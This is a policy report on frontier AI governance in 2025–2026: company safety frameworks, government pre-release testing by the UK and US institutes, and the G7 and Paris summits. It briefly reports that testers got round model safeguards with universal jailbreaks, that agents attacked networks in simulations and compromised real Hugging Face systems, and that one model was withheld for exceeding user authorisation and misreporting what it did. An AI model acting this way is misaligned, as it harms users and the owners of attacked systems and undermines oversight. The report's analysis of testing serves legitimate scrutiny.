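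Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company releases a model that has reached one of the thresholds only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. But in making that judgement, the body may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available. Other provisions are stricter than before. The framework now tracks some risks at an earlier stage, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, notes a higher standard of security against the theft of models that people could misuse.

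The best evidence on Meta and xAI is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for the non-profit SaferAI in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all 12 published frameworks. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model could fall below it if a rival's model had the same ability. xAI weakened its commitments between the February 2025 draft and the August version, changing "would" to "may" and making its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards optional.

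| Developer | Framework | Condition on releasing a dangerous model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Delay promised only for "highly capable" models, depending on what competitors do | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and an outside trust if the case leans on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | April 2025, in use in August 2026 | Sufficient safeguards first, adjustable if a rival releases without them | Company leadership; the board can reverse a decision |
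| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Remaining risk must be acceptable, given what is already public | An unnamed internal body |
| Meta | 2025 | Threshold applies only if the model adds a unique danger | A leadership team |
| xAI | August 2025 | Many of the steps are optional | Unclear |

None of the five companies still makes the Seoul promise without qualification. Four have made it depend in some way on what rivals do, and xAI has made much of its framework discretionary.

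The companies have a serious argument against pausing alone. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the dangerous models still get built, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses the income and the access to advanced models that it needs for safety research. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its pause commitment, though it added that the situation "has not yet arisen".

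This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it at once. Suppose Helix has promised not to release any model that raises the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid by more than one percentage point. Its new model would raise it by two points, but a rival then releases an unprotected model that does the same. Because attackers can already use the rival's model, Helix calculates that its own would add only a tenth of a point, and releases it. That estimate may well be right, but Helix's limit now depends on the least careful company in the market, and that company can use Helix's model to justify its next release. Stelling and colleagues describe the same concern, that relative standards could lead the companies to lower their safeguards together.

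It is harder to say whether the companies have broken the Seoul commitments. Signatories may define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", and a company could argue that these include rivals' models. Signatories may also change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic gave up the most explicit promise, but it also followed this procedure most closely, explaining its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at Google DeepMind and xAI. But paragraph IV has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, and Anthropic's present policy is hard to reconcile with it.

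### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave each criterion an initial score from 0 to 100%, and two others checked the results for consistency. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge.

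Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could have written better frameworks using existing practices.

Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to release a model, which was one of their stronger areas. But every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check. Outsiders may therefore know how a company approves models without knowing what it would reject.

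The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company with good safety practices but a thin document would score badly. They also deliberately chose a demanding standard. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, before the company replaced the pause commitment.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept an older set of promises. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for the answers. A company got a point only if those documents showed that it had done what it promised.

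The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

The study bears on Seoul because the signatories there reaffirmed a list of "best practices" that closely follows the White House commitments, from testing by outsiders to labelling AI-generated content. The low score for security is partly an effect of the method, since companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report on their progress after, for example, six months. The Seoul signatories accepted a deadline for their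 frameworks but not for reporting whether they had followed them.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company had broken its Seoul promises concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. It published one about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments.

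Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks, some by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. In the spring, it had said that it had not yet published a model card for the March version because that version was experimental.

Both sides could find support in the text. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations and to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing the risks. The parliamentarians could reasonably say that such a report is of little use if it comes out after the public has the model. But the signatories set no date for these reports and did not define "deploy", so Google could treat an experimental version that many people were using as something less than a full release.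 They also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders were involved.

Google's delay is easier to defend on the wording of the promise alone, though the parliamentarians have the better case about its purpose. The commitments name no body to hear complaints, so nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and Google kept the model on the market throughout. The Seoul summit did give the parliamentarians a published promise to quote, and Google felt the need to respond.

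xAI's conduct a few months later is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had undertaken in its own framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results in hacking tests exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final version, published the month after the release, no longer contained those thresholds. Going over a threshold would not have ruled out a release if xAI had added adequate safeguards. But outsiders lost the means of checking whether it needed to.

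### Looking for a release that was held back

If the promise works, at least one company should have delayed, narrowed or abandoned a model because of its framework. The most detailed recent case is OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that this unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, a conclusion it had come to the night before.

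OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It began automatically monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. When a test result came near a threshold set in advance, the company changed its conduct and told the public within a day, which is close to what the Seoul signatories described.

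OpenAI did not announce that it was withholding the model. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI rates that version Critical, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). A Critical rating therefore led to more safeguards but did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model in this line. Its framework allows such a release if OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient.

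The summit is also a poor explanation for the pause. OpenAI credited its Preparedness Framework, which it dated to December 2023, five months before Seoul. It did not mention the Seoul commitments. It had used the framework similarly in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The company's earlier policy is enough to explain both episodes. Seoul might have made it more awkward for OpenAI to abandon that policy, but no document shows this.

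The same difficulty applies to Anthropic, which gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 but whose policy is even older. A model delayed by one of the nine companies that wrote their first framework after Seoul would be much better evidence, because no earlier policy could explain the delay. No such case is publicly known, so the Seoul commitments have had no traceable effect on decisions to withhold a model.

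### What companies promised in New Delhi

The next set of company promises came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Leading global developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam had agreed to them. Like the Seoul commitments, they are voluntary. They have little to do with the dangers the companies discussed in Seoul, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described them as a pair of safety commitments.

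Under the first commitment, companies will give governments what Vaishnaw called "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs and other subjects, LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reported. The second commitment is about evaluating models in more languages and cultural settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

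Neither commitment covers whether or when to release a model. The information on use can only come from models already in use. The evaluations could matter more, because safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil, and a company that learned this before launch might fix them first. But the companies did not promise to run the evaluations before launch or to wait for the results.

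## Government testing of models before release

In pre-deployment testing, a government body or an outside expert evaluates a model before its release. Such testing was a main subject of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and has since become the main way for governments to learn what a model can do before release. The companies at the New Delhi summit made no commitments about it.

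### The Bletchley session

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, leaders from ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration but was not listed as a participant in this session.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, reports that governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken for frontier AI models". Testers should check models before and after deployment for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to share the results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely.

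Under the statement, governments ensure that models are tested, but companies don't have to wait for the results or fix the problems testers find. The UK government's description of this as a move away from companies having sole responsibility for deciding whether their models are safe is therefore generous. Testing is also mainly the responsibility of the country where a model is developed, under that country's own law. For most of the companies present, that country was the United States, so Britain could test their models only with their consent.

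In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to give Britain early access to their models. The idea of government testing therefore predated the summit. But the summit gained it the support of more governments and companies, and governments used the occasion to set up permanent bodies to do the testing.

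### The British and American institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit as its contribution to the plan. The institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models that companies would deploy in 2024. The United States announced a similar institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

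The AI Security Institute (AISI) has few formal powers. It describes itself as a research organisation within the British technology ministry (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Its evaluations of frontier models are voluntary (Young, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*, 2026). A company can refuse to hand over a model, and AISI can't forbid a release.

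CAISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. It announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the companies.

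By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had still not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total is a weak measure of influence on releases because NIST doesn't separate tests done before release from those done after. CAISI's testing may also not be why the unreleased models were off the market, since a company might have been weeks from launching one or might never have meant to sell it.

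### The testing network and its joint exercises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) built on that statement and launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy took part in the Bletchley session but did not join the network as separate members.

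The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages | Small differences in method can change results |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu | Safeguards vary by language, and so does the reliability of AI as a grader |
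| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

The first two exercises used open-weight models that anyone could already download, so their results came too late to affect those releases. In the third, the institutes said they cared more about methodological problems than about the models' performance. None of the published accounts mentions an unreleased model.

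The findings could still improve later tests. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu, an institute that tests only in English will overestimate the model's safety. But a developer would have to let the institute test the model before release, and membership of the network doesn't oblige any developer to do so.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK minister spoke mainly about people needing to trust AI before they adopt it. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed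 without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

The new name fits what the members had been doing, since all three exercises were about how to measure. It also signals a narrower ambition, because a network for measurement can report a result and leave others to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a judgment that a network of safety institutes might one day have been expected to make. The British AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that the network has "re-focused its work on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation".

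The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. The French institute, INESIA, published a companion piece on evaluating models when time and access are limited. It recommends that evaluators settle at the start which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. The company usually decides whether to release a model, so an institute can follow this advice only if the company explains what would make it delay the release.

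### How a test works

The first joint tests by the British and American institutes set the pattern for later ones. In late 2024, the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. In the limited time they had, they examined how much the models could help with biology, hacking and software development, including AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards. They shared their findings with each developer before release and published reports afterwards. The Claude report appeared on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the o1 report on 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI's release.

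In November 2026, for example, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra to find out whether such models could break into a well-defended company network without human help. OpenAI had already rated the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for hacking.

The legal basis for this testing is the developer's consent. No British law required OpenAI to submit the model. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 added another voluntary route to early access.

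OpenAI gave AISI more access than a customer gets by providing a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off. These safeguards are the training and filters that normally make the model refuse to help with hacking. Without them, testers can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model's median successful run took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours on the same test, so one run by a model that slow would take almost half of a four-day window. Testers can run several attempts at once, but they then have less chance to learn from one attempt before setting up the next.

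The measurement took place in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route left in for models to find.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
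| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the result a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

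The results may overstate or understate what the models can do. Nobody was defending the network in real time, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The safeguards were also off, so the test didn't measure what a member of the public could do with the released model. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one.

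The company receives the findings, though usually only the company and the testers know in what form and how soon. OpenAI publishes some of them. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two evaluations by AISI, one of the model's alignment and one of its monitorability, meaning how well people can follow its reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The card is dated 3 September, the day OpenAI released the model, so AISI must have had access before then.

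The public learns the details of government testing after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and AISI published its report two weeks later, on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported on another set of AISI results on 29 September, almost four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's systems rely on. The simulations touched no real systems.

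OpenAI kept the power to delay the release. AISI could only report its findings to the company or to other parts of the British government. CAISI's position is slightly different because evaluators from across the US government may take part in its tests, so a worrying result could reach officials with powers that CAISI lacks.

SecureBio, a private organisation, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks before release (SecureBio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*).

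| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI sends SecureBio updated versions |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests the model on Zero Energy |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

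AISI finished testing four days before the release. That left enough time to tighten a filter or restrict who gets certain features, but hardly enough to retrain the model and test it again. If AISI had found a problem that required retraining, fixing it would have meant postponing the launch, which the arrangement did not oblige OpenAI to do.

### Fixes, safeguards and delays

Government tests have led companies to fix their products. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version. OpenAI also said that AISI had submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, many of which led to changes.

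Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Testers from the two governments had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards on many requests, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than just blocking that method. The companies had good reason to publicise these stories, because the stories make them and the testers look competent. Still, each company named the tester, the problem and its response, the kind of link that was missing for the Seoul commitments.

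The evidence for a 2026 case is weaker. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks. AISI also found a universal jailbreak. The news service Guavy reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that nobody had verified whether the update worked.

The effect of testing on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested the model before deployment, and that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. This sequence suggests that the test influenced the release, but OpenAI had planned similar limits for GPT-6 Astra by 1 September, when it said that only a small group of testers would get that model's most advanced cyber capabilities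 at first. OpenAI would probably have restricted GPT-6.2 Astra even without AISI's results. The test may have led OpenAI to tighten the restrictions, or only made it more confident in a decision it had already made.

The best-documented repair before a release came from SecureBio's test of the same model. SecureBio found that an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests it should have refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the repair added a second layer of protection rather than closing a gap that users could have reached. SecureBio isn't a government body, and its work isn't evidence of what a summit achieved. But it shows that a developer can act on a tester's finding within weeks if the tester gets access early enough.

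No government test is publicly known to have delayed a release. OpenAI imposed the two clearest delays of 2026 itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, disclosed that the company had held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. As with its pause in August, OpenAI attributed the delay to its own framework, along with lessons from an incident in which its AI agents had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It named no government tester. It released the model on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

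Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Young reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done. AISI had evaluated the previous model's alignment, so it may have looked at this one too, but OpenAI didn't attribute the decision to anyone outside the company.

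Serious findings also don't always stop a release. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American institute routinely bypassed the model's built-in safeguards, but Anthropic released it anyway. This wasn't necessarily reckless, since other developers' models had the same weakness and Claude was far less capable than the models of 2026. But it was an early sign that neither Anthropic nor the institute treated passing the tests as a condition of release.

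Testing has therefore had a practical effect on safeguards and on what governments know, but no traceable effect on when models are released. The Bletchley summit deserves some of the credit, because Britain launched its institute there and the institute found several of the weaknesses. How much it deserves is uncertain, because companies had promised Britain early access before the summit, and most of them also had commercial reasons to want skilled outsiders to attack their products.

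The Zero Energy report has also been useful outside OpenAI. In response to it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences now. The report came out two weeks after the launch, which was late for those organisations, but the warning also applies to models that other developers have yet to release.

### Testing by consent

Critics object that the testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told reporters that developers shouldn't be solely responsible for safety. He wants government-approved regulators to verify that models are safe. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called independent tests by bodies such as AISI "critical", because companies have shown that the public can't rely on them alone.

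AISI is only partly independent. It chooses its own tests and publishes under its own name, but companies decide whether it gets a model, which version and for how long. Suppose a company gives government testers two weeks with a new model, then loses a large customer because of their published report. The company can offer them three days next time, or no access at all. Knowing this, even honest testers might soften a sentence to keep their access.

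No public evidence shows that AISI has done so. Its Zero Energy report was unflattering, but it also supported the Critical rating OpenAI had already given the model. The harder test of AISI's independence will come when it finds a danger just before a launch and the developer denies it.

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that developers give deeper access when they consent to testing, and there is good evidence for this. NIST says that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking. OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual biological safeguards. A tester with only the public version would have been refused much of the time and could not have produced the Zero Energy results.

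Cooperation improves tests, but a legal duty would not necessarily make them worse. A law could require a developer to hand over a version without safeguards, and the EU can already demand access to models. The main risk is that a company under compulsion would supply only what the law listed and withhold informal help, such as an engineer who explains why a test keeps failing. A government could reduce that risk by keeping voluntary agreements for the detailed work and using compulsion only when a company refuses or allows too little time for testing.

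Voluntary testing also leaves out companies that never agree to it. Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek are not among the five developers in CAISI's announcements of 2024 and May 2026. An institute can download and test their open-weight models without permission, but only after release.

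## Company chiefs at the table with heads of government

Government institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, which gives the heads of a few companies a large say in what governments learn and when. On 17 June 2026, several of these company heads had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. Over the next six months, some of them signed a declaration in Paris with governments and helped write a set of principles launched at Buckingham Palace.

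### Lunch at Évian

The lunch took place on the last day of the summit. Its theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2026), so the leaders were there to discuss how, rather than whether, companies should release AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, as did Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and Marc Benioff of the software firm Salesforce. Smaller developers came from the other six G7 countries: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. The leaders of the summit's guest countries, including India and Brazil, also attended.

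Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only one summit before Évian at which G7 leaders met business representatives in a formal session. That was at Deauville in 2011, when the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, invited the heads of internet companies. Businesses normally address the G7 through a recognised group, the Business 7, which makes recommendations on many subjects, but at Évian the leaders met selected firms to discuss a single technology.

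Axios' *New global order* describes company chiefs at the G7 summit as "treated like heads of nation-states". President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and President Macron between Amodei and Benioff. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders. The comparison is limited, because only the G7 leaders adopted the summit's texts.

Journalists could not attend the lunch, so the public record consists of remarks that participants later repeated or confirmed. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He asked for an international forum that would set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries a place to cooperate. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. Amodei urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter" over the introduction of advanced AI.

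Amodei had particular reason to worry about splintering because, five days earlier, his company had taken its two newest models offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Macron told reporters it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI firms could lose value if they cut customers off without notice, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory, praising American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly and arguing that both sides would gain if Europe could use the best ones.

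Altman told the allies that he appreciated their sovereignty, but that OpenAI was an American company and "will be governed by the laws of the United States". He could not promise them a model that the US government might forbid OpenAI to supply.

In the remarks that became public, nobody asked a company to delay a model or test it longer. The Europeans mainly wanted to be sure of getting American models at all. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press that those present had discussed several governance proposals and that "the consensus was we need something".

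### What the leaders adopted

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Évian, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals, but none was mainly about AI. They discuss frontier models in one paragraph of the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where they make three requests of officials.

The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups. They set no deadline, ask for no report, and say nothing in the paragraph about testing models before release or about who may have them.

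techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the officials' task as "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability and jobs. The leaders' own verb was weaker, since ministers can discuss a risk without ever reaching a view on it. Tech companies have a place in these discussions, because the leaders ask the finance officials to work with their representatives.

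News about the summit mixed this text with ideas that had much less behind them.

| Status | Content | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Requests to finance officials and cyber experts to discuss frontier AI and share information | All G7 leaders, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea |
| Announced by the host | A platform on which democracies would develop common standards and share what they learn about cybersecurity | Macron, who said the leaders had agreed on it |
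| Proposed | An international forum; a US-led standards body | Altman; Hassabis |
| Reported by unnamed sources | A scheme to give allies access to advanced US models | Three diplomats |

At the closing press conference, Macron said that the democracies would work on the platform over the following months and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). A leaders' call on frontier AI followed that month. Macron's main argument for regulating frontier models was that they must not reach authoritarian regimes or people who could threaten society. This argument concerns who receives a model, so a government could accept it without wanting to delay any release.

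In Bitter's account of the summit, the leaders agreed to work towards impartial evaluations and common standards. This is closer to Macron's press conference and Altman's speech than to the growth statement, which contains neither idea.

Kirton points to the G7's record of keeping its promises on digital technology. On average, members complied with 91% of their commitments on AI, quantum and digital matters from the previous summit in Kananaskis, and the United States complied with 84%. But a high score on the Évian paragraph would mean little, because ministers can comply with it by holding a meeting.

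Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) attributes the summit's thin result to how France set the agenda. The organisers left out subjects on which the US government would not engage, including broad rules for digital technology. The leaders therefore did not address what the article calls the "urgent need for stronger public guardrails on AI development". This approach avoided a public quarrel, which was significant in 2026, but it also meant that the group hardly discussed the question on which its members most disagreed.

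### The allied access scheme

The US directive had created an immediate problem for the allies. Anthropic's Mythos was built to find flaws in computer code, so it could help defenders to repair their systems and attackers to break into them. Before the directive, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could look for weaknesses in their own networks. These organisations included hospitals and other health bodies, communications firms, and power and water suppliers. The EU was also seeking access to study the model. After 12 June, foreign defenders might face attacks using systems like Mythos without being able to use the best American systems to protect themselves.

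At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries raised this with American officials, mainly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that they discussed letting selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). The Financial Times first reported the idea.

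President Trump's executive order of 2 June also uses the term "trusted partners", but for the organisations that receive a model before the public does. The allied access scheme was instead meant to help foreigners whom the directive had shut out altogether.

One of the sources said that the partners could be countries or companies. Suppose a hospital group in Arvonia, the imaginary country from earlier sections, wants to use an American model to look for security holes in its network. If Arvonia is the partner, its government could choose the hospital group and vouch for it. If the partners are companies, the hospital group would itself have to be listed as a partner, and Arvonia's government may have no part in the decision. Either way, the US government would presumably have the last word, because it had imposed the restriction and only it could grant exceptions.

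The American position was unclear even during the summit. A White House official told Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". On the same day, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse them access. This secondhand report from a partisan outlet is weak evidence, and a refusal on 16 June could also have been an opening position in the talks.

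In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the US government was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these recipients themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. If CNBC's sources were right, the government had gained the kind of control needed for an allied access scheme, but there is no sign that it used this control to admit allies as a group.

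As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have adopted or formally dropped the scheme. It was a proposal to change who receives a model, which is closer to a release decision than anything the leaders adopted at Évian. But no document or official statement links it to access that anyone later received.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

The next large meeting of leaders and company chiefs took place on 9 November 2026, when Macron hosted talks at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. They included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The talks produced their own text, the Paris Declaration, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

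Five of its promises concern what happens to a model before or after release. The table uses the wording of the version that the Dutch government published.

| Promise | Bearing on release | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish findings in a standard format | Indirect, since no test has to come before release | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings; no deadline |
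| Signatories will ensure strict compliance with safety standards throughout a model's life | Direct, if a country has a standard for release | Covers only standards "established or recognized" by national authorities |
| Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support outside evaluation | Direct, but with no date for either | Evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
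| Developers will have mechanisms to shut models down | Direct, since a shutdown can reverse a release | Covers only operations "within their control"; nothing says when to use them |
| Signatories will share information and early warnings about serious incidents | Mostly after release | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

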